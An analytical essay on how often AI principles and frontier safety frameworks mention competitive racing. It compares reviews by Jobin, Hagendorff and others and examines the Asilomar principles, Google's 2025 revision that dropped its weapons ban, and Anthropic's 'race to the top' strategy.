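# Why company and government AI principles rarely mention competitive racing

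## What AI principles are and what it means for one to mention a race

AI principles are published statements of the values or rules that an organisation or state says should guide artificial intelligence (AI). They usually have no legal force. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 of them and described the typical form as a list of items, each with a heading such as "fairness" or "transparency" and a few words of explanation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 well-known texts of very different lengths. Microsoft's had 75 words, and one from the engineers' association IEEE had more than 108,000.

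Companies and governments write the largest shares of AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Academic and research institutions had issued nine, intergovernmental bodies eight, and nonprofits and professional societies seven each. American and British issuers accounted for 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country had issued its own. Issuers addressed 24 of the documents to people within their own sphere, such as employees, and 27 to several groups at once.

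Most of these texts appeared within a few years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 117 issued between 2015 and 2020. Research and professional bodies were among the first to issue them, and companies issued the most. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard study of such documents, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set seemed to arrive "every other day". From 2023, attention moved to more specific promises by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a review by an international panel of experts, reports that at least twelve companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

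### Principles, strategies, commitments, frameworks and laws

A list of AI principles states what its author values, while a strategy sets goals and proposes ways to reach them. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Arbel and Tokson describe it in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), aims for global dominance through measures such as cutting red tape. Reviews of AI principles sometimes include strategies and other kinds of documents. Jobin and colleagues counted an Indian discussion paper on a national AI strategy among their 84 guidelines, and Hagendorff's 21 include a long research report on malicious uses of AI. Including such documents can distort a count of how often principles mention a race, because the author of a strategy has far more reason to talk about rivals.

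A voluntary commitment is a promise to do something specific, which a company often makes alongside its competitors and at a government's request. Frontier developers made such promises to the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI, rates these promises and the companies' own safety policies, taken together, lowest on institutional design, even though the companies had invested more in safety than any law required.

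Those safety policies, also called safety frameworks, are more detailed still. They set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the company tightens security and monitors use in real time. The framework of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, requires it to halt further development when a model is in the top tier of risk, until the safeguards meet a set standard. Both examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

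The European Union, South Korea and California have all passed laws that impose duties on AI developers whether or not the developers agree to them. The EU and California now rely partly on the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A sentence about competitors may therefore have legal weight in a company's safety framework, though it usually has none in a list of principles.

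### What racing means

In a racing dynamic, each developer or state gives up some safety for speed because it expects its rivals to do the same. For example, two television stations on election night would both rather check the count before naming a winner. Each suspects that the other will go first, so both call the result early. Neither gains viewers, and the public hears more wrong calls. A company that skimps on testing out of carelessness is also doing something dangerous, but it isn't racing, because its choice doesn't depend on what it expects rivals to do.

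Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone loses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how AI companies could face one. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a company may spend less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their safety spending too. Once they all have, their order is much the same as before, but every system is riskier.

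The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation. The race doesn't need a finish line, because a company may hurry simply to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have raised minimum safety standards in older industries. Some collective action problems, such as price wars, benefit the public. Unsafe AI is more like pollution, because much of the harm falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers.

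It is less certain how closely real AI development fits this picture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponent's previous choices. This is decent support for the mechanism among people playing a simplified game, but it can't settle what a company's board would do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) also fairly cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can change the outcome.

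Experts still rate the danger highly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities the same average severity score, 3.49 out of 5, the highest of any risk. It put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from competition, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6%. These figures are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies, but they make it odd that people writing rules for safe AI leave the subject out.

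### Companies, states and weapons

"The AI race" can mean a contest between companies, a contest between states, or an arms race. Companies compete for customers, money and staff, and a firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. States compete for economic and military strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may face a similar choice between advancing AI at home and adopting safety measures that could slow it, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting comparable measures.

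"Arms race" is a narrower term. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an essay from a Washington think tank, argues against using it for AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. The essay takes its strict definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, based on how fast defence spending grows. That spending has historically grown by 4 to 5% a year in real terms, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 20 or 25%. By this definition, states can compete hard over military AI without being in an arms race, though they may still cut corners on testing if they believe they are in one.

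The distinction matters because a document may cover one of these contests and ignore the others. A declaration against an arms race in autonomous weapons can leave out companies that rush chatbots to market. Reviewers have sometimes missed this distinction. Hagendorff's comparison has a single row for "dual-use problem, military, AI arms race", and a warning about commercial haste does not clearly fit there. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) separates the military race from the corporate one, which is better practice, if only because the remedies differ. A weapons treaty, for example, would not affect when a company releases a chatbot.

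### Silence, hazard, contest and condition

A passage mentions a race if it refers to rivals, whether companies or states, and connects them with how fast or how carefully someone develops AI. The race doesn't have to be real. Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line, and that talk of a race may help bring one about, but a government that writes about winning has still mentioned a race.

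That leaves four possibilities. The example sentences are inventions.

| Treatment | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Writes nothing that passes both tests | "Our AI will be fair, transparent and safe, and we will work with others to share its benefits." |
| Race as hazard | Treats competition as a danger to be reduced | "Developers should not let the fear of being overtaken shorten their safety tests." |
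| Race as contest | Treats competition as something to win | "Our country must build the most powerful AI before its rivals do." |
| Race as condition | Makes the author's own duties depend on what competitors do | "We will hold back a model that fails our tests unless a competitor has already released one like it." |

A simple search for the word "race" would mix up different uses of it. OpenAI's Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, gives the risk of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" as a reason to take more time, while the US Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", treats competition as a reason to hurry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians use the race with China to argue for light regulation at home, so a document full of racing language may come from someone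 who wants fewer precautions. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" also appears in lists unrelated to competition, such as "gender, race, sexual orientation".

The labels apply to individual passages because one document can fit several labels. For example, a company might condemn racing early in a document and later reserve the right to respond to a rival.

A principle that mentions only "cooperation" doesn't count as mentioning a race. Zeng and colleagues filed the phrases "arms race" and "race avoiding", from a set of principles by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, under the topic of collaboration. This is understandable, since rivals who cooperate may race less. But a firm that promises to collaborate with universities hasn't said what it will do when a competitor speeds up. In the same study, corporate principles mentioned collaboration more than other principles did, and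 counting those mentions would credit companies with a concern they haven't expressed. A principle would count if it spelled out the stricter sense that Askell and colleagues give "cooperation", in which each company maintains an acceptable level of spending on safety, on the understanding that the others will too, and continues to compete in everything else.

The word "innovation" does not count as mentioning a race, because a government can want more innovation without having a rival in mind. A promise to test models thoroughly does not count either. A race would erode testing, but an organization can promise to test without considering the race.

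Some wordings are hard to classify. "Leadership in responsible AI" is often just advertising, and it counts as race as contest only if the document names or clearly implies a rival. "Commercial pressure" may come from shareholders or customers, so it counts as race as hazard only if the document links it to competitors. "Fair competition" usually expresses a concern about monopoly, which is nearly the opposite of a concern about racing.

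The most awkward case is "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to what existing models already pose. Some companies use it to define the risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that several safety frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. Such a clause may not contain the word "race" or "competition". But it is still race as condition if the company owes less caution once its rivals have released something equally dangerous, because its duties then depend on what competitors do.

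These definitions let us ask how rarely AI principles mention a race and which authors mention it. It is harder to tell from the principles alone why other authors leave it out. Zeng and colleagues caution that a missing topic may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than a lack of thought, so the evidence has to come partly from what the same authors say elsewhere. Mentioning a race may also make no difference, since a company can deplore it and keep competing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A statement about competitors matters little unless its author acts differently when a competitor pulls ahead.

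## What large reviews of AI principles counted

Researchers have reviewed AI principles in bulk several times, mostly to find out which values the documents share. None of five prominent reviews includes among its main results a count of how often the documents mention a competitive race. The reviews do contain some clues, and they show how easily a count can leave out a rare topic.

### The samples and the main results

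Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents by searching four online lists of AI guidelines, up to 200 Google results for each of six phrases such as "ethical AI", and the references of the documents they had already found. They kept adding documents until April 2019. Of the 84, 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 the avoidance of harm and 60 responsibility. Solidarity was the rarest of the eleven principles they counted, with six documents.

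*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) focused more on disagreement. It compared 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019, and scored each on 25 topics, with 0 for absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. Companies concentrated on problems that seem to have technical fixes, such as biased algorithms. Public bodies put more weight on unemployment and economic growth, and nongovernmental organisations covered a wider set of topics, including misinformation.

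*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard study by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, covered 36 documents. It identified 47 principles and grouped them under eight themes, which include human control of technology and professional responsibility but not competition.

Hagendorff chose 21 documents for their relevance to the international debate and left out most corporate policies, keeping a few that the press had made famous. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. The smallest and most recent sample is in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), which examined 18 sets of principles as part of a much wider survey of work up to January 2023.

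### Where a race could have shown up

One member of Jobin and colleagues' team tagged every relevant passage in the 84 documents, producing 3,457 tags, which the team then sorted into themes. One theme is "arms race", listed among risks such as surveillance and manipulation. But the team published frequencies only for the ethical principles, which accounted for 1,180 of the tags, about a third. The paper therefore doesn't show how many documents mentioned an arms race, though at least one must have.

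The OpenAI Charter, which explicitly warns of a competitive race, is among the 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues cite it for benefiting humanity, limiting concentrations of power and avoiding conflicts of interest, but they don't discuss its warning about racing. The closest concern in their account of possible harms, from a document by Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is that technology might outpace regulation, which involves speed but not rivals.

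They also included only the ethics section of some long documents, such as the Indian strategy paper and a House of Lords report on AI in Britain. This makes the documents easier to compare but leaves out the chapters where a government is most likely to discuss its competitors.

About a third of the 21 documents have a mark in Hagendorff's combined row for dual use, military AI and an arms race. This figure may overstate how many express concern about racing, because a document could get the mark for discussing autonomous weapons alone. It may also understate the number, because Hagendorff generally marked an issue only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, so one sentence about rivals in a long report would not count. The table doesn't show which error is larger.

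Even a count of zero in such a review needs careful reading. Hagendorff writes that none of the 21 guidelines discusses existential threats, but one of them, the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, names existential risks in one item. A single line would normally fall short of the paragraph rule, but Hagendorff relaxes that rule for very short texts, and the Asilomar list has only 646 words.

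Broad themes can also hide mentions of racing. If a document asked engineers not to skip tests in order to beat a rival, the scheme that Fjeld and colleagues used would probably count this as professional responsibility or safety, and the results would not show the mention of a rival. Schiff and colleagues concede that choosing topics is partly subjective and that they may have missed important ones. But they kept an open list of topics outside their 25 and gave passing mentions a separate score, so their method looks the best suited of the five to finding a rare theme. Anyone who wanted to count mentions of racing could reasonably start from their public database.

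Jobin and colleagues found calls for cooperation "across disciplines and stakeholders", but these needn't include competitors, so they don't show that the principles addressed racing. Companies did discuss very advanced AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising an earlier review, reports that corporations mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) much more than other authors did.

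### Hagendorff's argument about the race

Hagendorff also discusses the AI race outside the table, arguing that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe has made the fear of inferiority a main motive for AI research. Military rivalry adds to this fear, because each side expects a better-armed opponent to overrun it if it fails to keep pace. People who think this way come to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them. Technical precautions and dialogue between companies or research groups also become less likely. In Hagendorff's view, this holds whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", because believing in it is enough to make people reckless.

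The proposed remedy is to stop dividing the world into in-groups and out-groups, so that global cooperation on safe AI can replace the race. This seems too hopeful. Better attitudes might make an agreement easier to reach, but a company with no ill will toward its rivals can still lose by slowing down alone.

The diagnosis is more convincing, but it draws on earlier writing about AI races, not on the 21 documents, so it isn't evidence of what they contain. It is also mostly about countries. Elsewhere in the paper, Hagendorff remarks that in business "speed is everything in many cases" and that skipping ethics is the path of least resistance, but he never connects these remarks to the discussion of the race. Racing is also missing from the paper's long list of topics that guidelines neglect, which includes electronic waste and the trolley problem, presumably because the row on arms races seemed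 to cover it.

### What industry and government documents left out

Leech and colleagues organised their survey around ten problems that they think the world must solve by 2050 if AI is to turn out well. Racing clearly fits under the eighth, which covers both the misuse of AI and "competition, cooperation, and coordination between countries and other key actors". They describe the geopolitical side of this problem as a collective action problem, so they were alert to the mechanism when they read the principles.

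They found that governments gave the eighth problem too little emphasis, and named three neglected subjects: geopolitical impact, international cooperation, and ways of "avoiding racial conflict". The last phrase is odd in a list about relations between states. It may be an editing mistake for "avoiding a race", though this is a guess. If so, it would be the most direct finding about racing in any of these reviews.

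Industry principles stressed the benefits of AI but entirely omitted the coming shock to the labour market, the regulation of AI and environmental sustainability. Competition is not among these omissions, so at least one industry document presumably touched on the eighth problem. It may have addressed only misuse, since Google and DeepMind both disavow work on AI weapons.

Perhaps more relevant here, they also found that few of the 18 documents, whoever wrote them, addressed future AI systems or expressed caution about dangerous capabilities. Much of the worry about racing concerns systems that nobody has built yet. An author who writes only about the fairness and privacy of today's products has little reason to ask what happens if a competitor builds something much more powerful first.

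All this rests on just 18 documents. They include principles from only four AI developers (OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepMind), and Google owns DeepMind. Leech and colleagues describe the omissions in words and give no number for competition in their text.

### How the choice of documents changes the rate

Even with a perfect codebook, the results would depend on which documents were sampled. In a hypothetical set of 100 statements of principles, 40 come from companies, 40 from governments and 20 from nonprofits. Two of the company documents mention a race, as do four of the government ones and ten of the nonprofit ones. That is 16% of the full set, but only 7.5% of the company and government documents. The same arithmetic applies to any real sample.

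| Sample | Documents | Mention a race | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Company documents excluded | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| Company documents only | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Nonprofit documents only | 20 | 10 | 50% |

A reviewer who left out corporate policies would report a rate almost 50% higher than one who included them, even if both read every document correctly.

The kind of company in a sample can matter as much as the number of companies. Hagendorff excluded most corporate policies, but four of the 21 documents (19%) still come from individual technology companies listed as industry in the table, not far below the 23% in Jobin and colleagues' sample. Hagendorff's four are Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, while the larger sample also includes Deutsche Telekom, the Finnish financial group OP and the accounting-software firm Sage. A bank that uses AI to serve its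 customers isn't racing to train the most capable model, so there is no special reason to expect its principles to mention such a race. A low rate of mentions among companies in a sample like this would therefore be little evidence about frontier developers.

How a review classifies documents can also change the result. Jobin and colleagues filed the OpenAI Charter under nonprofits, which was reasonable in 2019, but most readers would now count OpenAI as a company. As a hypothetical example, if the charter were the only document among their seven from nonprofits and 19 from companies to mention a race, the rates would be 14% for nonprofits and zero for companies. Counting it as a company document would reverse the comparison, to zero for nonprofits and 5% for companies.

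Counting several documents from one organisation also distorts small samples. Three of Hagendorff's 21 documents are AI Now Institute reports, so a topic raised in all three would gain 14 percentage points from that organisation alone. Two more are successive versions of the IEEE's guidelines. Schiff and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping only the latest version of each document.

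The hardest limitation to get around is the age of the samples. Those of Hagendorff, Jobin and colleagues, and Schiff and colleagues all end in 2019. Even the 18 documents that Leech and colleagues read include nothing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, founded in 2021. None of the samples contains a safety framework, because frontier developers only began publishing those in 2023. The reviews therefore can't show whether authors have mentioned racing more often since then, or whether frontier developers now write about it differently from other companies. They also don't distinguish authors who condemn a race from authors who mean to win it, which would require reading what the documents say about competitors.

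## How documents by nonprofits and companies treat competition

Most of the best-known documents by nonprofits and companies don't mention a race. Of the few that do, some treat it as a danger and others as something to win. Reading the documents individually also shows details that the reviews' tables miss, such as where competition comes in a list and what else changed when it appeared.

### The Asilomar Principles

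The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain one of the clearest warnings about racing in any list of AI principles. The institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, drew up the list around a conference at Asilomar, California. The fifth of the 23 principles has the heading "Race Avoidance" and reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The heading presents racing as a hazard, but the sentence below it mentions neither a race nor competitors. Without the heading, a reader could take it for a general appeal to cooperate on safety.

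Principle 18 states that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It also treats a race as a hazard, but it is addressed mainly to states, so the list covers military and commercial racing separately.

The two principles also appear in different parts of the list. The arms race is under "Ethics and Values", while Race Avoidance is under "Research Issues", straight after a principle about a culture of cooperation and trust among researchers. Neither is among the five "Longer-term Issues", so the drafters seem to have thought of corner-cutting as a matter of how research teams behave now. The last of those five is indirectly relevant to racing. Under that principle, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". If the benefits have to be shared, developers lose less by coming second and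 have less reason to hurry. The principle still doesn't count as a mention of racing, because it doesn't connect rivals with speed or care.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected opinions from earlier reports, condensed them into a draft list of principles and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At the conference, small groups revised the draft, sometimes producing several versions of the same principle, and then everyone voted on each version. The final list included only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Industry leaders attended, so the idea that developers might cut corners in a race can't have been very controversial, even among people whose companies might be racing.

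Requiring 90% approval also favours wording that requires little of anyone. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal that developers must show their safety tests to competitors, and 15 of them work for companies that would refuse. The proposal gets 85% and fails, while a general call to cooperate passes. The actual principle doesn't specify which safety standards it means, who would check them, or what a team should do if a competitor cuts corners anyway.

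*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) criticizes the principles more broadly. It calls many of them vague and argues that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build AI set the terms on which others would govern it. It traces this approach to a 1975 conference at the same place, where biologists wrote safety rules for their own work on genetic engineering. Race Avoidance fits this criticism fairly well, since it asks developers to cooperate with one another and gives regulators no role. But if the industry had wanted only flattering principles, it would not have needed to approve a principle implying that its members may skimp on safety.

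By August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. Research leaders at Facebook and Apple had also endorsed the list, and California's legislature had just done so. But these people signed as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything. Google's own principles, published that June, included nothing like Race Avoidance.

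Whether the principle could work depends partly on why companies race, and its supporters disagreed about that. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the institute, collected their opinions. The psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners "an act of selfishness", and thought the only reason to race at the expense of safety was to win a disproportionate share of the benefits. Musk gave a defensive reason, saying that if a company holds back while its competitor races, "they will crush you".

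Greene's account seems too narrow. A company can cut corners without expecting to gain anything, because it expects to lose more by being slow. If selfishness is the cause, a better research culture might be enough, which is roughly what the philosopher Patrick Lin proposed in the same article. If Musk is right, even well-meaning teams need assurance that the others will hold back too. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, doubted that anyone could police such an arrangement and thought it would depend on people accepting the principle.

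### Nonprofits that leave racing out

Other nonprofit and expert documents don't follow Asilomar's example. The Montreal Declaration, which a group led by the Université de Montréal published in 2018, has ten principles, ranging from well-being and privacy to sustainable development. None of them is about racing.

The final version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* sets out eight general principles, such as transparency, accountability and competence, and none is about racing either. This is more surprising because John Havens, an executive director at the IEEE, told Conn in 2017 that he "couldn't agree more" with Race Avoidance. He thought that careful work on safety would win a company trust and lead to a better product, so cutting corners also meant "cutting innovation". If he was right, a careful company has little to fear from a hasty one, and there is little need for a principle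 about racing. That may be one reason for the omission, though committees also leave out many things their members believe.

Some of the documents that don't mention competition are by people who worry a great deal about advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, leaves it out even though Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head competing companies, all signed it. The whole text, which a California State Assembly document reproduces, is one sentence of 22 words. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

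The Future of Life Institute hasn't always mentioned racing. Its 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, described AI companies as caught in an out-of-control race. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 100,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The call does not mention competition.

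The statement counts as silent on racing under the definitions used here, but it would be wrong to conclude that the problem was overlooked. A ban applies to every developer at once, so none of them loses ground by obeying it, provided that they all do. Someone who thought racing was the main problem could reasonably ask for a ban without ever using the word "racing".

The 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, is harder to classify. It recalls how scientists and governments coordinated during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe, and calls for similar coordination on AI. The comparison evokes rival powers, but the statement doesn't connect their rivalry with haste or carelessness, so on a strict reading it does not quite count as mentioning competitive racing.

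### The usual company list

Most large technology companies have short, similar lists of AI principles. Microsoft's has six headings: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Meta's five are nearly the same but also include user control and governance. Amazon has eight, including explainability and "veracity". IBM has three somewhat different principles: AI should augment human intelligence, data belongs to whoever created it, and technology should be transparent and explainable.

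These headings all describe qualities of a product or of how a company treats the people who use it, and none is about competition. An engineer can at least try to check a product for these qualities. Racing is a fact about the company's situation, and no feature of a chatbot would show whether its maker had released it two months early because of a rival. A list organised around the product therefore has no natural place for racing, whatever its writers think about the issue.

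The Partnership on AI had more reason to mention competition. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 as a nonprofit in which competitors could work together on the effects of AI. Its eight tenets don't support Conn's view that its existence was a sign that companies recognised the dangers of a race and wanted to address them. The last tenet asks for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers, which is almost the same as Asilomar's fourth principle, but no tenet corresponds to the fifth or mentions the competition that makes cooperation hard.

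### Google's principles before and after 2025

Google offers the best comparison because it rewrote its principles and publicly explained the change. The original list, which Google published in June 2018, has seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of AI that the company promised not to pursue. The word "race" occurs once, in a list of personal characteristics that includes ethnicity and gender. Google calls itself "a leader in AI" but doesn't mention any competitors, so the document counts as silent on competition.

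Two passages come close to mentioning competition. At the end, Google recalls a 2004 founders' letter that put the long term first, even if that meant giving something up in the short term, and adds that the company still believes in this. That presumably includes losing ground to competitors, but Google doesn't say so. In the seventh objective, Google lists the factors it will weigh when deciding whether a use of its technology is acceptable, including whether the technology is "unique or more generally available".

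The availability factor resembles the marginal-risk clauses in some safety frameworks, since Google might feel freer to supply what is already easy to get elsewhere. But it's unclear from the passage whether availability counts for or against supplying a technology, and the passage doesn't mention competitors. So it isn't quite an example of treating the race as a condition, which became more important later.

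On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 list with *Our AI Principles*, which has three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". Like the 2018 list, it doesn't mention competitors, but it has much more about speed. Google now wants to be "bold in rapidly innovating and deploying AI", and one item praises "rapid iteration". The 2018 promise to make AI systems "appropriately cautious" is gone. None of this mentions a race, but the tone has clearly changed.

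In *Responsible AI*, the Google blog post that announced the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, write that "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". The next paragraph begins "With that backdrop, we're updating our own AI Principles", which makes the competition part of the setting for the new principles. Hassabis and Manyika describe the race as a contest between states. They don't write about Google's own rivalry with companies such as OpenAI, which is the kind of race most likely to affect when Google releases a model.

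At the same time, Google removed the list of things it would not do. That list had ruled out four kinds of technology:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, although Google allowed itself to proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

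The blog post doesn't mention that the list has gone. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that the wording was missing and that Google had first published its principles after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage.

Google's new text keeps some of the old content in a weaker form. It still mentions international law and human rights, as things that oversight should help Google align with, and it keeps the test that likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. The 2018 version combined that test with a flat ban on weapons, which the new text no longer includes.

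Suppose an allied government asks Google for software that picks targets for missiles. Under its 2018 principles, Google would have to refuse, whatever the benefits, because the software's main purpose is to help injure people. Under the 2025 principles, staff weigh the benefits against the risks, and they can argue that the ally will fall behind a hostile state if Google refuses. Competition can now affect the decision, even though the principles still don't mention it.

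The revised text still seems to be in effect. Google (2026) writes in its latest report on responsible AI that the principles "we updated last year" continue to guide its work.

### What the wording can't show about Google's reasons

Comparing the versions shows what changed, when it changed, and how Google explained it at the time, but it can't show that global competition was the reason for dropping the weapons ban. The mention of competition appeared when the ban was dropped, and the blog post links competition to the revision as a whole, but authors choose their explanations with their readers in mind.

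Hassabis gave his own account soon afterwards in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that "our values and our intent has not changed", but that capable models had become available from many developers, Chinese and Western, and that democratic values had come under threat. He gave Perrigo (2025) much the same reasons two months later in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, adding that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He meant that Google had always weighed benefits against harms and still did.

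Google's 2018 principles already listed availability as a factor, so the point about availability was not just an excuse invented for the occasion. It is also a point about competitors, because Google's refusal to supply a model protects fewer people if anyone can download a similarly good one from a rival. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and if they all do, no developer's restraint has much effect.

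Hassabis's examples are less convincing. He told both interviewers that Google could help defend against cyberattacks and biological threats. But the 2018 text expressly allowed cybersecurity work with governments and the military, and nothing in it forbade defensive biology, so Google didn't need to drop its ban on weapons to do either. It also isn't obvious why competition between states would require dropping the promise about surveillance. Perhaps Google wanted more flexibility than these examples suggest, or thought the line between defensive work and weapons had become hard to draw. It may also have wanted military contracts. Perrigo points out that Google already sold its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries.

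In July 2026, a researcher who had left DeepMind over its work with the Pentagon sharply disputed Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed. The researcher's essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, compared the claim with the promises Google had deleted. The wording of the principles alone supports the researcher, because Google kept the balancing test but removed two explicit prohibitions, which most readers would call a change of principle. The wording doesn't establish what Hassabis intended.

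In the same week as the first interview, Hassabis also said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Someone can regret a race and still want a particular side to come first. But a reader who had only the blog post wouldn't learn that Hassabis, who co-wrote it, thought the competition itself was dangerous.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

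Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay about why the company exists, describes racing as a hazard. Anthropic expects that AI's impact may be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, possibly within a decade. It warns that such rapid progress may set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. The essay describes the problem more fully than the Asilomar principles do, because it covers both companies and countries and explains what racing would lead to.

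Anthropic also writes about its own conduct. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed. The company meant this as evidence of restraint, and holding back a product for that long is a real sacrifice. But the restraint ended as others caught up, so this passage comes close to race as condition, although it describes a past decision and contains no promise about future ones.

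Anthropic's best-known remedy is in a different document, its careers page *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. According to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the idea is that a developer first shows it can be among the leaders while still putting safety first, and then makes safety a reason for customers to choose its products. Its competitors then have to become safer too, to avoid losing those customers.

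This doesn't fit the four-way scheme neatly. It passes both tests because it mentions rivals and connects them with how carefully they develop AI. The nearest label is "race as contest", since Anthropic intends to lead. But the contest is over safety, and a company that won it in the way Anthropic hopes would make its competitors more careful. Havens made a similar argument about trust six years before *Core Views*.

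Competition pushes companies to fix problems that customers can see. The LessWrong essay grants that unreliable models annoy their users and that companies then rush to fix the fault, sometimes over a weekend. This pressure should be much weaker where the harm falls on someone else. A customer who uses a model to write software has no commercial reason to care whether it could also help a stranger make a biological weapon, and may not be able to find out. Guarding against such dangers makes the model more expensive without giving that customer any visible advantage.

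The strategy also requires Anthropic to stay near the front, because other companies would not fear losing customers to a safety-minded company that was two years behind. Anthropic therefore has to compete at close to full speed to make the race safer, and this may make everyone else hurry as well. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core Views*, Matuschak complains that the essay does not discuss incentives, although Anthropic's founders, investors and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak also complains that it does not discuss how other labs would respond to what Anthropic does. The second complaint is a little harsh, given the passage about holding Claude back. The first seems right, and it matters more for Anthropic than for most companies, because its case for existing depends on being able to compete without giving in to those incentives.

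### Concern with advanced AI, or nonprofit status?

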